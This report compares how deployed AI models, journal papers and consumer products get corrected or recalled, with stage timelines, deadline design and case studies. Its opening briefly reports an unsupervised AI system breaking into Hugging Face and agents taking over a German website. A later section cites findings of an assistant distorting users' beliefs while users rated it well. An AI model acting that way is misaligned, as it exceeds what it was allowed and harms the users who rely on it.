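# Correction and recall processes for deployed AI: timelines, delay and deadline design

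## What a correction process must do and where its time goes

A correction process for deployed AI is a procedure for deciding what to do about a model that someone has reported as harmful. Someone has to decide, by some date, whether to leave the model alone, repair it, restrict it or withdraw it. Scientific journals face the same problem when a published paper turns out to be wrong, as do carmakers when a part fails on the road and software companies when a researcher finds a security hole in a widely used program.

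The problem became practical in Europe in September 2026, after two incidents involving OpenAI's systems. In one, an OpenAI system that no human was supervising broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. In the other, thousands of the company's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German website. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, responded that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw, or even recall AI models", according to the agency report in Naharnet's *Get AI models 'under control', EU tells tech firms after hacks* (2026). His response did not cover how long the Commission would take to do so.

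### Models, responsible parties and kinds of correction

A provider is the company or group that develops a model and makes it available. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work, such as a hospital that builds a patient service on an OpenAI model. The EU AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include a separate term, "downstream provider", for a firm that builds a model into its own AI system. In ordinary use, "deployer" covers that firm too.

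How far a correction can reach depends mostly on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that the provider controls, so one change there reaches every user. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download them, keep them and run a copy without the developer's permission.

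Four words for corrections recur, and everyday speech mixes them up. Suppose that a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice about drug doses.

- A patch removes or blocks the fault while the product stays in use. The provider might retrain the chatbot, or add a filter that stops answers about doses.
- A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one. It helps only if the earlier version did not have the fault.
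- A withdrawal stops further supply. New customers can no longer get the chatbot.
- A recall deals with what customers already have, by returning it, disabling it or taking it out of service.

Withdrawing a toaster means removing it from shops, while recalling it means getting it back from people's kitchens, which is far harder. The AI Act keeps this distinction, but it nearly disappears with a hosted model, because customers hold only a connection to the provider's servers. When the provider switches the model off, new supply and existing use end at the same moment. Withdrawal and recall remain separate only in marginal cases, where a provider refuses new customers but keeps serving existing ones, or has given a partner company its own copy of the parameters. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how AI companies should respond to incidents, advised developers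 to handle such partnerships carefully for this reason.

Open-weight models, by contrast, are hard to correct once released. A provider can delete the download page, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of such models, states that nobody can recall them after release. Patches are also unreliable, because users can decline the new version or remove its safeguards through further training. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warned that harmful capabilities can spread through open weights "rapidly and irreversibly". O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because they judged restrictions on them "largely unenforceable". The remaining option is to publish a better version and persuade people to switch to it.

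### The five stages

Any correction, of a paper, a car or a model, passes through five stages.

- Discovery runs from the first harm until someone recognises that the product is at fault.
- Report runs from that recognition until the information reaches a person with the power to act.
- Decision runs from the arrival of the report until that person orders a measure or refuses one.
- Remedy runs from the order until the fix or restriction is ready.
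- Uptake runs from then until the correction has reached the affected copies or users. The word also names a quantity, the share of them that it has reached so far.

O'Brien and colleagues divided the work differently, into preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Their list, borrowed from cybersecurity, is good for identifying the jobs a company must staff but less useful for finding lost time. "Execution" covers both the decision to act and the steps that carry it out, so a company that took two months to decide and an hour to act would see one slow stage and no indication of why. The list also has no separate stage for uptake, which is reasonable for the hosted models they had in mind.

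Discovery can't rely on user complaints alone, because users sometimes like a harmful model. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined feedback from users of Anthropic's assistant Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the baseline to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. A provider that waits for complaints about this kind of fault may wait a long time, and deadlines on the later stages won't shorten that wait.

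Two correction processes can take the same total time and still have quite different problems. In the two invented timelines below, Process A corrects a hosted chatbot, and Process B corrects a model that runs on users' own machines.

| Stage | Process A (days) | Process B (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 10 | 10 |
| Report | 5 | 5 |
| Decision | 70 | 3 |
| Remedy | 4 | 12 |
| Uptake | 1 | 60 |
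| Total | 90 | 90 |

Processes A and B both take three months, but a reformer who knew only that could easily pick the wrong rule to speed them up. In Process A, the provider and the authority argue for ten weeks about whether the fault is real, and once they agree, the chatbot is fixed for everyone within days. A rule that every decision must come within seven days would cut this process from 90 days to 27. In Process B, the decision is quick, but the corrected version spreads slowly because users have to install it. The seven-day rule would not shorten Process B, where automatic updates or direct notices to users would help much more.

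### Due process and its price

The decision stage is long in many systems partly because the accused party has a right to due process. This means notice of the complaint, a chance to answer it, reasons for the decision, a decider with no stake in the result, and a way to appeal. Some of these steps may come soon after the decision instead of before it, and courts have constitutional tests for how much of a hearing must come first.

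Providers need these protections because reports can be mistaken, or filed in bad faith by a rival or a user with a grudge. Even an honest tester may mistake a fault in a deployer's product for a fault in the underlying model. The provider needs notice to point out such errors, and reasons to know what it would have to repair. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to disable two hosted models, three days after launch according to Stan's *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details of the concern.

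A shutdown can also harm deployers by breaking the products they have built on a model. O'Brien and colleagues noted that in certain industries this could cause deaths or serious economic damage. The authority often first learns about such users at a hearing.

Each of these protections takes time, though, and gives someone a chance to hold up the process. A provider can ask for more time to answer, dispute the decider's impartiality, or appeal and keep the model running until the appeal is over. These requests may be sincere, but it is hard to tell from outside whether they are sincere or tactical, so it is hard to fix the problem by asking people to behave better.

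### What counts as a stall

A stall is delay that continues because a party gains from it and nothing happens when time runs out. Both conditions are necessary. A laboratory that needs three weeks to reproduce a fault is not stalling if nobody gains from the delay. A provider that would gain from waiting has no opportunity to stall if its model goes offline on Friday unless it answers. A party can stall by staying silent as easily as by objecting if the rules attach no consequence to a failure to reply.

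Providers have several motives to delay a correction. O'Brien and colleagues listed damage to reputation, lost revenue, legal risk and the fear that a company which pulls its model will lose ground to less careful competitors. They expected the problem to get worse the longer a model stays on the market, as more customers come to depend on it and use it for more sensitive purposes. Delay therefore makes the eventual correction more expensive, which gives providers another reason to delay. Officials can have a motive too, because a wrong shutdown is usually easier to trace to them than harm that continued during an investigation.

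The AI Act has an example of this missing consequence. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Before doing so, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, for which the article sets no time limit. A provider that keeps selling during the talks gains from every extra week, and nothing in the article takes effect automatically if the talks drag on. The dialogue is optional, so officials who see the danger can skip it, but the article has no safeguard if they fail to see it.

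No process is immune to delay. Investigators need time, people appeal in good faith, and a deadline cannot reveal a fault that nobody has noticed. The realistic aim is for inaction to trigger protection. Suppose an authority has ten days to decide on a serious report. Usually, the model stays fully available until the authority decides, however late that is. Under a protective arrangement, a restriction starts automatically on the eleventh day and lasts until the decision. The default on expiry is what happens automatically when a deadline passes without a decision. Changing that default from availability to restriction gives the provider a reason to want a quick decision. The provider can still ask for another month, but its model would be restricted in the meantime.

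Such a deadline works only if its clock start and tolling rules are well chosen. The clock start is the event from which the days are counted. If the ten days begin when the provider confirms that a report is complete, the provider can postpone the deadline by delaying confirmation. Tolling means pausing the clock while some condition lasts. If the clock pauses until the provider hands over its documents, slower providers get more time.

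A protective default gives accusers something to gain from delay. A competitor could file a weak report and hope that a busy authority lets the ten days lapse. Officials might also reject reports hastily on day nine to avoid the automatic result. Both risks are good reasons to keep the default narrow and easy to reverse, and to give the provider a prompt hearing once it applies. They are weaker reasons for leaving the model untouched, because then the people it may be harming bear the whole burden of an undecided case.

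### What a day of delay costs

A rough calculation puts a size on that cost:

serious harms = users per day × rate of serious harm per user per day × days to correction

As an illustration, suppose a hosted service has 100 million users a day and a fault that seriously harms one in a million of them each day. The fault would cause 100 serious harms a day.

| Time to correction | Serious harms |
|---|---|
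| 3 days | 300 |
| 90 days | 9,000 |
| 2 years (730 days) | 73,000 |

A rate of one in a million is probably not too high. Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier on 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. They calculated that this rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day if there were 100 million conversations daily. They found signs that the user had adopted or acted on a distorted belief in 0.048%, which they considered a likely undercount. These rates can't be used directly in the formula, because they are per conversation, not per user, and a distorted belief is often much less than a serious harm. But they show that a rare fault in a popular model can affect tens of thousands of conversations a day.

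The formula assumes that the rate stays constant and that everyone remains exposed until the last day, but neither has to be true. In user feedback from late 2024 to late 2025, Sharma and colleagues saw a rise in the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, for reasons they could not establish. Exposure also falls gradually when users adopt the corrected version gradually. If that version spreads at a steady pace over the 60 days in Process B, the average user is exposed for 60 days in total, compared with 89.5 in Process A. At 100 harms a day, Process B results in 6,000 harms and Process A in 8,950, although both processes take the same time.

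An interim measure (a temporary restriction imposed before the facts are finally decided) changes the result more than either. If the provider in Process A blocks the faulty function on the day the report arrives, exposure ends after 15 days, with 1,500 harms. The parties can then take the full 70 days to argue about the fault without losing any right of reply.

The same multiplication applies when the authority acts on a report that turns out to be wrong. If it shut the whole service down for 90 days, users would lose 9 billion user-days of a working product. Blocking one function for the same period would do far less harm, which is a large part of the case for starting with a narrow restriction when the evidence is still weak.

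If the model had 10,000 users a day instead of 100 million, the one-in-a-million fault would cause about one serious harm in 90 days, and an authority could reasonably take a few weeks to hear from everyone involved. A severity level is the grade of harm and urgency that determines which deadlines apply to a case. It therefore has to reflect both how many people use the model and how badly the model can hurt one of them.

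## How long journal retractions take and why

A retraction is a journal's public notice that readers should no longer rely on a paper, which usually stays online with the notice attached. Journals have issued tens of thousands of retractions, so they provide a good record of how a correction process works when the accused can argue back and nobody enforces deadlines.

### From complaint to notice

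Most large publishers follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for journals and publishers. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, confirmed that nine of the ten publishers in the comparison belonged to it. A typical case runs in this order:

1. A reader writes to the editor with reasons to doubt a paper.
2. The editor asks the authors for an explanation, and sometimes for their original data.
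3. If the answer does not settle the matter, the editor asks the authors' university or hospital to investigate.
4. The editor decides whether to retract the paper, correct it or leave it alone.
5. The journal publishes a notice.
6. Databases, libraries and other researchers pick up the notice.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the decision stage. Their order dates back at least to 2012, when Wager and Kleinert, writing on COPE's behalf in *Cooperation between research institutions and journals on research integrity cases*, advised editors to contact the authors first and their employer only if the reply was unsatisfactory. Each step waits for the one before it, so one slow reply delays all the later steps.

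COPE sets no deadline for retractions. Under its *Retraction guidelines* (2025), editors should publish the notice as soon as they are confident that the paper is seriously flawed. Nancy Chescheir, who chairs COPE, explained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that the time needed to reach a decision varies too widely for a fixed limit. The guidelines list things that should not delay a retraction, including uncooperative authors and an unfinished investigation at their institution. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand researcher whose complaints have led to many retractions, welcomed the list but called the advice on timing "too vague". He wanted journals to publish the notice within a few weeks of deciding to retract, and said publication can now take many months.

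In November 2026, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed voluntary targets for journals in *Corrections and Retractions*. Under these targets, an editor should ideally have assessed a complaint by week 4. By week 12 the journal should have published a final or interim notice, or be close to a decision, and by week 25 it should have resolved most cases.

### Expressions of concern

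An expression of concern is an interim warning that a journal attaches to a paper while doubts about it are unresolved. Readers learn of the problem early, the paper stays available, and its authors can still respond. COPE recommends one when the doubts are credible but the editor lacks the information to decide, or when an inquiry will probably last several months. The editor may later clear, correct or retract the paper, but the warning can stay permanently if nobody resolves the doubts.

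Editors use expressions of concern unevenly. Oppenlaender counted 2,293 of them and 46,087 retractions. SAGE, a social science and medical publisher, had 467 expressions of concern and 1,217 retractions, while the engineering society IEEE had one and 10,094. *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance* records much heavier use for papers from a single French research institute, with 270 expressions of concern and 64 retractions.

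Few retracted papers seem to have carried a warning first. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reviewed 887 retracted papers in one branch of genetics and found that only 40 had received a correction or an expression of concern before the retraction. For those 40, the median time from the early notice to the retraction was 8.9 months.

Expressions of concern can also come very late. *Retraction and correction of scientific articles due to conflicts of interest* covers 97 papers that received one a median of 2,444 days, or nearly seven years, after publication. Some of that time probably passed before anyone complained. But COPE leaves it to the editor to notice that a case is taking too long and issue the warning. No warning appears automatically after a set number of weeks, so a case the editor neglects can go without one.

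### Two years from publication

Most studies of retraction times measure from the paper's publication date because that date is public. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, according to *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report on the National Academies' work.

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined 107 million works published between 1992 and 2021, of which journals had retracted about 31,000. It estimated a median retraction lag of about 2.0 years for the most recent decade (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 3.0).

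Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, found a similar figure for 25,480 retracted research articles, with a median of 640 days and a mean of 1,045. The mean is higher because of a long tail of old papers, one of which stood for 81 years. The middle half of retractions took between 285 and 1,387 days. Papers with fabricated data or similarly serious misconduct took longer to retract than others, whereas a system with severity levels would aim to handle the most serious cases fastest.

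Joëts and Mignon also saw shorter lags for more recent papers and suggested better editorial practice as a possible reason. Some of that fall occurs because their data ended in 2023, so a paper published in 2022 could enter the sample only if its journal retracted it within two years.

The typical lag also depends heavily on the publisher. In Oppenlaender's comparison of 46,087 retractions from 1997 to early 2026, publishers' median lags ranged from weeks to years. Mass retractions explain part of the variation between publishers. Hindawi, an open-access publisher, accounted for a quarter of the sample, and its retractions spiked in 2022 and 2023. The computing society ACM issued 347 of its 354 retractions in one quarter of 2021, when it withdrew two sets of conference proceedings.

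These studies have two limitations as a guide to setting deadlines. They include only papers that a journal eventually retracted, so faulty papers that nobody acts on do not affect the median. They also combine the time to discover a fault with the time to decide on a retraction. Suppose one paper's fault goes unnoticed for 23 months, and the journal retracts the paper a month after the first complaint. Another paper draws a complaint one month after publication, and the editor takes 23 months to retract it. Both count as 24 months, but a decision deadline would help only with the second.

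### From complaint to decision

The best evidence on the decision stage comes from complaints made by Ben Mol, an obstetrician at Monash University in Australia, and his team. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* (Shivantha, Au and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. While preparing medical reviews and guidelines, the team looked for suspicious studies and checked them against a list of warning signs, such as implausible timelines, dropout rates or outcomes. It then emailed detailed concerns to the editors and publishers, asked them to investigate under COPE's procedure, and wrote again if six months passed without news.

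Between November 2017 and April 2024 the team reported 891 papers in 206 journals. By the end of that period, most had no outcome.

| Status on 30 April 2024 | Papers | Share of all 891 |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted | 152 | 17% |
| Expression of concern | 75 | 8% |
| Corrected | 6 | 1% |
| Closed without action | 30 | 3% |
| No decision | 628 | 70% |

The team counted an expression of concern as an outcome, although COPE usually intends it as a temporary step. Excluding the 75 papers that received one, journals had fully resolved 188 complaints, or 21%.

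The 2024 preprint *Publishers’ Post-Publication Response on Concerns Regarding False Data in Clinical Research*, by Shivantha, Au and colleagues, reported a median time to a decision of 16 months. The journal version reported 38 months for the same 891 papers and 263 outcomes. The most likely explanation is that the preprint's figure covers only complaints that had received a decision, while the later figure also accounts for those still waiting.

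Suppose a critic has sent ten complaints. Editors decide two of them after 10 months, one after 20 and one after 30. The other six are still undecided when the study ends. Four of these are recent and have waited only 12 months, while two have waited 36. The median time to a decision is 15 months for the four decided complaints, but this leaves out the six undecided ones, including the two that have waited longest.

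The journal version used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers often use for trials in which some patients are still alive when the study ends. An unfinished case counts for as long as the researchers have followed it, then drops out of the calculation. Each time a case is decided, the method multiplies the previous result by the share of cases still under observation that remain open.

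| Months since complaint | Open cases under observation | Decided that month | Estimated share still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 = 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 30 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The estimate falls below half at 30 months, so that is the median, twice the figure for decided cases alone. The method can produce a median even though editors have decided only four of the ten complaints, because it assumes that recent complaints will move at the same pace as the older ones did.

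The real data fit this explanation well. If half of all complaints were decided within 16 months, editors should have decided at least half of the 351 sent in 2022, because all of them were at least 16 months old when the study closed. They had decided 78. Of the 187 complaints sent in 2021, which were 28 to 40 months old by then, 96 were still open, which is about the number expected if the median were 38 months.

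Conference slides by Shivantha, Au and colleagues, *Post-Publication Response on Concerns raised Regarding False Data in clinical research*, gave a median of 11 months for the journal *Fertility and Sterility*. The team's published paper gave 31 months for the same 57 complaints, with almost the same number decided. The published abstract describes the 38-month estimate as covering "articles with a decision", but according to the statistical methods, it also includes pending papers.

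A person sending a complaint today should therefore expect a wait closer to 38 months than 16. A regulator who measured only closed cases would repeat the preprint's mistake, and a provider could then appear faster by never closing difficult cases.

The cohort is a limited guide to journals in general because the complainants chose the papers, 674 of the 891 came from Egypt, and most concerned women's health. The complainants' suspicions were usually right in the cases editors decided, 86% of which ended in a retraction or an expression of concern. That rate may not hold for the pending papers if editors dealt with the clearest cases first. Slow correction also occurs elsewhere. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 papers on brain haemorrhage with suspect images, and by July 2025 editors had taken visible action on only about a third of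 them.

### Why decisions take so long

Retraction Watch's *Critics face legal threats as journal takes more than three years* describes one of Mol's complaints, about a 2015 trial of progesterone in twin pregnancies. In November 2017 Mol told the journal's editor that the article contained "impossible findings". The editor invited him to submit a letter for publication, but Mol declined because he had made a formal complaint. Two years later he and about ten other researchers wrote again, saying they suspected that most or all of the patients did not exist. The journal retracted the paper in July 2021, 44 months after Mol's first email.

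The editor's stated reason was that the authors had not obtained the ethics approval they claimed in the article. Their university was still investigating the data. An editor can check an ethics approval without deciding whether anyone committed fraud, so much of the 44 months was probably avoidable. The National Academies recommend that in all cases the editor judge whether readers can rely on the paper and the institution judge whether someone is to blame, with neither having to wait for the other.

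Universities also have a conflict of interest when they investigate suspected fraud, because a finding of fraud damages their own reputation. Shivantha and colleagues criticised COPE for relying on universities despite this, and noted that editors and publishers have a conflict too.

Confidentiality slows retractions further. It protects authors from public accusations that may be false, but it also keeps people who each hold part of the evidence from sharing it. The National Academies warn that delays and errors follow when editors and institutions investigate the same concerns without talking to each other. An author with doubtful papers in five journals may face five separate inquiries. Confidentiality also doesn't always protect the complainant. *Experience With Communications to Medical Journals Requesting Investigation Into Published Articles*, Mol, Thornton and Li's earlier report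 on the campaign, describes editors who copied the complainant into their letters to the authors, and one who named the complainant in an editorial.

Some accused researchers respond with legal threats. In the progesterone case, one of the trial's authors spoke of legal action against the editors. A researcher whose review relied on the trial told Mol that his emails could amount to fraudulent misrepresentation. Retraction Watch's *High-profile ob-gyn accused of duplicating data threatens to sue critic* (2024) reported a similar threat against Mol from another obstetrician. The head of an Italian medical society accused Mol of timing his complaint about the obstetrician to interfere with an election the obstetrician was running in. These cases show that critics and editors face personal risk, but they don't show how many months legal threats add to a retraction on average.

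The evidence on staffing is less direct. Shivantha and colleagues found editors handling complaints by email, where files and correspondence easily go missing, and argued that many editors need training to recognise false data. Venturini and colleagues estimated that the share of papers that journals eventually retract has doubled about every 5.6 years, and warned about the strain on editors.

Even so, lack of staff can't fully explain the differences between publishers that face similar complaints. Karger decided seven of its nine complaints, with a median of 7 months. Elsevier had decided 30% of its 204, and its median was 42 months. One contraception journal at Taylor & Francis resolved 19 of its 24 complaints and retracted 18 papers, while *Contraception*, an Elsevier journal, had resolved none of its 11. The mix of cases may explain part of this, but how a journal is run also matters.

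Journals face few consequences for handling complaints slowly. In 2023 a committee of the British House of Commons recommended that publishers answer complaints within two months. Publishers in the cohort were far from doing so, and 156 journals had not concluded any of the team's complaints. An editor who leaves a complaint unanswered usually just gets another email from Mol, while one who retracts a paper may face an angry author and perhaps a lawsuit.

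Some of the delay is justified. EMAS's *Scientific and ethical concerns after publication* (2025), guidance from the European menopause society, asks editors to give authors enough time to reply and to remember that old data may no longer exist. It also warns that evidence of an author's "bad character" can lead to false conclusions, which is a risk in any campaign that moves from one suspect paper to the author's other work.

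An editor who treats silence as consent can also make mistakes. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication*, an editorial written partly by members of the journal's editorial board, objected to the retraction of a 2000 paper on the weedkiller glyphosate. The editor had retracted the paper after a single unanswered message to the only surviving author, who had retired. According to the editorial, the editor had not contacted other people who knew how the paper came about, or mentioned an earlier university inquiry that found no support for the ghostwriting allegations. A deadline for replies is fairer when the editor tries hard to reach everyone affected and will reopen the case if someone answers late.

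### The Surgisphere exception

Journals can move much faster. In May 2020, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published studies of Covid-19 patients by Mandeep Mehra and colleagues. Both used hospital records that a small American company, Surgisphere, claimed to have collected from around the world. The *Lancet* study linked the drug hydroxychloroquine to higher death rates, and the World Health Organization paused its trial of the drug. Outside researchers soon noticed implausible numbers. The journals published expressions of concern at the start of June and retracted both papers on 4 June, less than two weeks after the *Lancet* study was published.

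Public attention helped, because hundreds of specialists were reading the papers closely and patients' treatment depended on them. The more useful difference is that retraction did not have to wait for proof of fabrication or for a university to finish an inquiry. When Surgisphere refused to give independent reviewers the full records, Mehra and two of his co-authors on the *Lancet* paper asked for the retraction themselves because they could no longer vouch for the data.

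An author who withholds data can ordinarily prolong an investigation because the editor has less to judge, but in the Surgisphere case the refusal ended it. Editors could let a refusal end investigations of obscure papers too, by giving authors a fixed period to produce their data and publishing a warning if they don't. They could not count on authors to request retraction themselves, since in the progesterone case the authors opposed it to the end.

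### After the notice

Researchers kept citing the Surgisphere work despite its quick retraction. Joëts and Mignon found that one of the papers had 1,872 citations by February 2025, nearly all of which must have appeared after the retraction. Some of the citing authors were presumably discussing the scandal, so the count overstates how many people still believed the result.

Journals are sometimes slow to publish a retraction even after deciding on it. Mol and colleagues found six such retractions that were still unpublished nine months later. Oppenlaender found that 9,526 of IEEE's retractions came with little or no explanation, which makes it hard for readers to judge whether related work by the same authors is safe to use.

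Even a clear retraction notice can't change the copies people have already downloaded, much as deleting an open-weight model's download page leaves existing copies running. It also doesn't correct later work that relied on the paper. Medical reviews pool the results of many trials, and guideline committees rely on those reviews, so a false trial can continue to affect treatment after it is retracted. Shivantha and colleagues described a device for caesarean births whose guidelines changed only after a journal retracted the main trial, five years after the first concerns. They also found that a later review suggesting a benefit from sildenafil in pregnancy had included a retracted trial of the drug. On Wikipedia, problematic citations of retracted papers have persisted for a median of 3.68 years.

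Some users of research have stopped waiting for journals to act. An international guideline on polycystic ovary syndrome excluded 45% of otherwise eligible trials because they did not meet its standards of trustworthiness. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine dropped a trial from its thyroid guideline, even though the journal had only corrected the trial and not retracted it, and reversed its advice to prescribe a thyroid hormone to some infertile women.

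## How long product recalls take and why

A safety agency usually needs the manufacturer's cooperation to get a dangerous product off the market, because ordering a recall takes much longer than agreeing on one. A journal, by contrast, can retract a paper without anyone's permission.

There seems to be no reliable published median for the time from first complaint to recall for household goods, cars or medical devices. Most of what is known about the full interval comes from individual cases, usually bad ones. These cases show where delays can occur, but not how much time a typical recall loses.

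### Why most recalls are negotiated

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates thousands of types of household product. It can order a manufacturer to stop selling a product and to repair, replace or refund the units already sold, but Title 15 of the U.S. Code requires it to offer a formal hearing first, which resembles a trial. It can skip the hearing only if the product is "imminently hazardous" and the agency has already sued in federal court. Contested cases can last for years, so the agency nearly always asks for a recall instead of ordering one.

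GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the office that checks federal agencies for Congress, counted 259 voluntary recalls in fiscal year 2019, covering about 20 million units. "Voluntary" means the firm agreed to the terms. When the commission's staff suspect a defect, they open a case, assess the evidence, and then negotiate a corrective action plan with the firm. The product can usually stay on sale until they reach a deal.

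In May 2021 a woman told the agency that her PowerXL juicer had exploded and cut her stomach. According to *Safe at Home* (2024), a report by the consumer group Public Interest Network, 261 people eventually complained about the juicer, and 47 of the complaints involved injuries. The company recalled 469,000 of the juicers in the United States in June 2023, two years after her report.

The agency grades hazards from Class A, where death or grievous injury is likely, down to Class C. But GAO found that the agency had the same time goals for every defect case, regardless of class, and didn't follow its own procedure for putting the riskiest new cases first.

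Cases proceed more easily when a product breaks a written safety rule, because staff don't have to prove that its design is defective. Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, counted 208 recalls that cited rule violations, nearly half of the year's total, up from about 14% between 2016 and 2020. Consumers reported only two minor injuries and no deaths from those 208 products. Some of them may never have been very dangerous, but a clear rule lets an authority act before anyone is badly hurt.

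### The duty to report and the Fast Track

A manufacturer, importer or retailer must "immediately inform" the agency when it has information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. Under agency rules, "immediately" means within 24 hours, but a firm that is unsure normally has up to ten working days to investigate. The weak point is the start of the clock, which depends on how the firm interprets its own complaints. It can blame 20 broken hinges on careless customers and conclude that it has nothing to report.

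Since August 1995 the agency has offered firms a quicker route called Fast Track. The firm stops selling the product at once and prepares a recall that offers consumers a refund, replacement or repair. In return, staff don't make a preliminary finding that the product is defective, which an injured customer's lawyer might use against the firm. The agency also avoids an investigation.

The Fast Track target is 20 working days, or about four weeks, which in 2018 CPSC counted from the firm's initial report. CPSC's *Fast Track Questions* now asks for a full report with a plan that is "ready to be implemented within 20 working days". The plan must include an approved remedy, a joint news release, a shop poster, arrangements for returning the product, and letters to everyone in the supply chain. Firms that fall behind get a warning and can then lose their place in the programme.

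Fast Track shows that an agency and a willing firm can do the paperwork for a recall in a month. It helps much less when the firm disputes the hazard. According to CPSC, some companies don't join because they haven't decided whether to cooperate, and others because they can't move quickly enough. Comparing Fast Track with ordinary recalls would therefore overstate how much time the programme itself saves.

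### Section 6(b), step by step

While the agency and the firm negotiate, the agency could in principle warn the public. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act makes that harder. It applies to information from which the public could readily identify the manufacturer. The text in CPSC's *Consumer Product Safety Act* sets out this sequence:

1. The agency sends the firm a summary of what it plans to publish, at least 15 days in advance. Before 2008 the minimum was 30 days.
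2. The firm can comment, and can ask the agency to publish its comments alongside the warning.
3. The agency takes reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate, that publishing it is fair, and that doing so serves the purposes of the Act.
4. If the firm claims that the information is inaccurate and the agency still wants to publish, it gives at least five more days' notice.
5. Before that period ends, the firm can ask a federal court to block publication. The court can do so if the agency failed to take the reasonable steps.
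6. If the agency says that public safety requires a quick ruling, the court must decide within 30 days of its request.

If the agency publishes something inaccurate or misleading, it must retract it as prominently as it published it.

The minimum periods add up to 20 days without a lawsuit, or about 50 days with a lawsuit and a quick ruling. The Act does not limit how long the agency may spend drafting the warning or answering the firm's comments, and the court has a 30-day limit only if the agency asks for one.

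The agency can shorten the notice periods by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip them if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, if it has sued over an imminent hazard, or if it has begun formal proceedings. The public can also read consumers' complaints on the agency's website, SaferProducts.gov.

Other parts of section 6 are stricter. When a firm reports its own product, the agency generally can't disclose the report until it has issued a formal complaint, accepted a settlement, obtained the firm's consent or made a public safety finding. A firm can also mark documents as trade secrets. If the agency disagrees and the firm asks a court for a stay, the documents remain secret until the court rules on that request, even if the firm's objection has no merit.

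In *Delay and Secrecy*, Gregg (2019) argued for the repeal of section 6(b) on behalf of the consumer group Public Citizen, calling the process an "effective veto". That overstates the firm's legal power, since the agency can publish over the firm's objection, and courts have mostly sided with the agency in the lawsuits Gregg described. But a small agency may avoid a dispute even when it expects to win, and it can do so by issuing a vague warning, which needs no notice and carries no risk of a lawsuit.

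Section 6(b) also covers documents that journalists and others request under freedom of information law, which adds a lot of work. Gregg reported that the agency sent 6,639 notices to manufacturers in 2014, mostly by post. In 203 cases, it wrote again to overrule a claim that the information was inaccurate. The agency proposed simpler rules that year and was still revising the proposal nine years later.

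### Rock 'n Play and Peloton

Fisher-Price sold the Rock 'n Play, a sloping seat, as a place for babies to sleep. On 31 May 2018 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission warned parents about "inclined sleep products". It knew of infant deaths but named no brand, and many parents wouldn't have recognised their own product from the industry's term for it.

The product's name became public because of a clerical error. Agency staff sent data to the magazine *Consumer Reports* without removing the product names, and the magazine's journalists found at least 19 deaths linked to the Rock 'n Play. The agency and Fisher-Price named the product in a warning shortly before the magazine published its article in April 2019. Fisher-Price recalled all 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays on 12 April, 316 days after the alert that didn't name the product.

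Much of the 316-day delay came from the agency's choice not to start the notice process. If it had sent its notice on the day of the alert, it could have named the product by late July 2018, even if Fisher-Price had sued and lost, and sooner with a public safety finding. Gregg blamed section 6(b) for the missing name, and it probably did discourage the agency, but the notice periods can't account for the whole delay.

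The agency did name the Peloton Tread+, a home treadmill that could pull children, pets and objects under its rear end. Peloton began receiving reports of this in December 2018 but did not report the problem to the agency until March 2021. By then it had more than 150 reports, including 13 injuries and a child's death.

On 17 April 2021 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission told Peloton Tread+ owners with small children or pets to stop using the treadmill. Peloton publicly rejected the warning as inaccurate and misleading. On 5 May it agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. Its chief executive, John Foley, said that "Peloton made a mistake in our initial response", FOX 17 reported. The company later paid a civil penalty of about $19 million for reporting the hazard late.

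The public dispute lasted 18 days, much less than the roughly 27 months Peloton had stayed silent. Naming the product seems to have ended the negotiation quickly, though the child's death and the videos of accidents also put pressure on the company. A shorter notice period under section 6(b) would have made little difference to the total delay, because the agency could not issue a warning based on reports it had not received.

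### Warnings without the firm's agreement

The agency has recently made much more use of unilateral warnings, which it publishes without the firm's agreement. CPSC (2026) announced a record 542 recalls and warnings for 2025, 32% more than in 2024. Mays counted 422 recalls and calculated that there would have been 541 if every firm named in a warning had cooperated. These figures imply about 120 warnings in 2025, and the growth rates in the two sources suggest about 80 in 2024.

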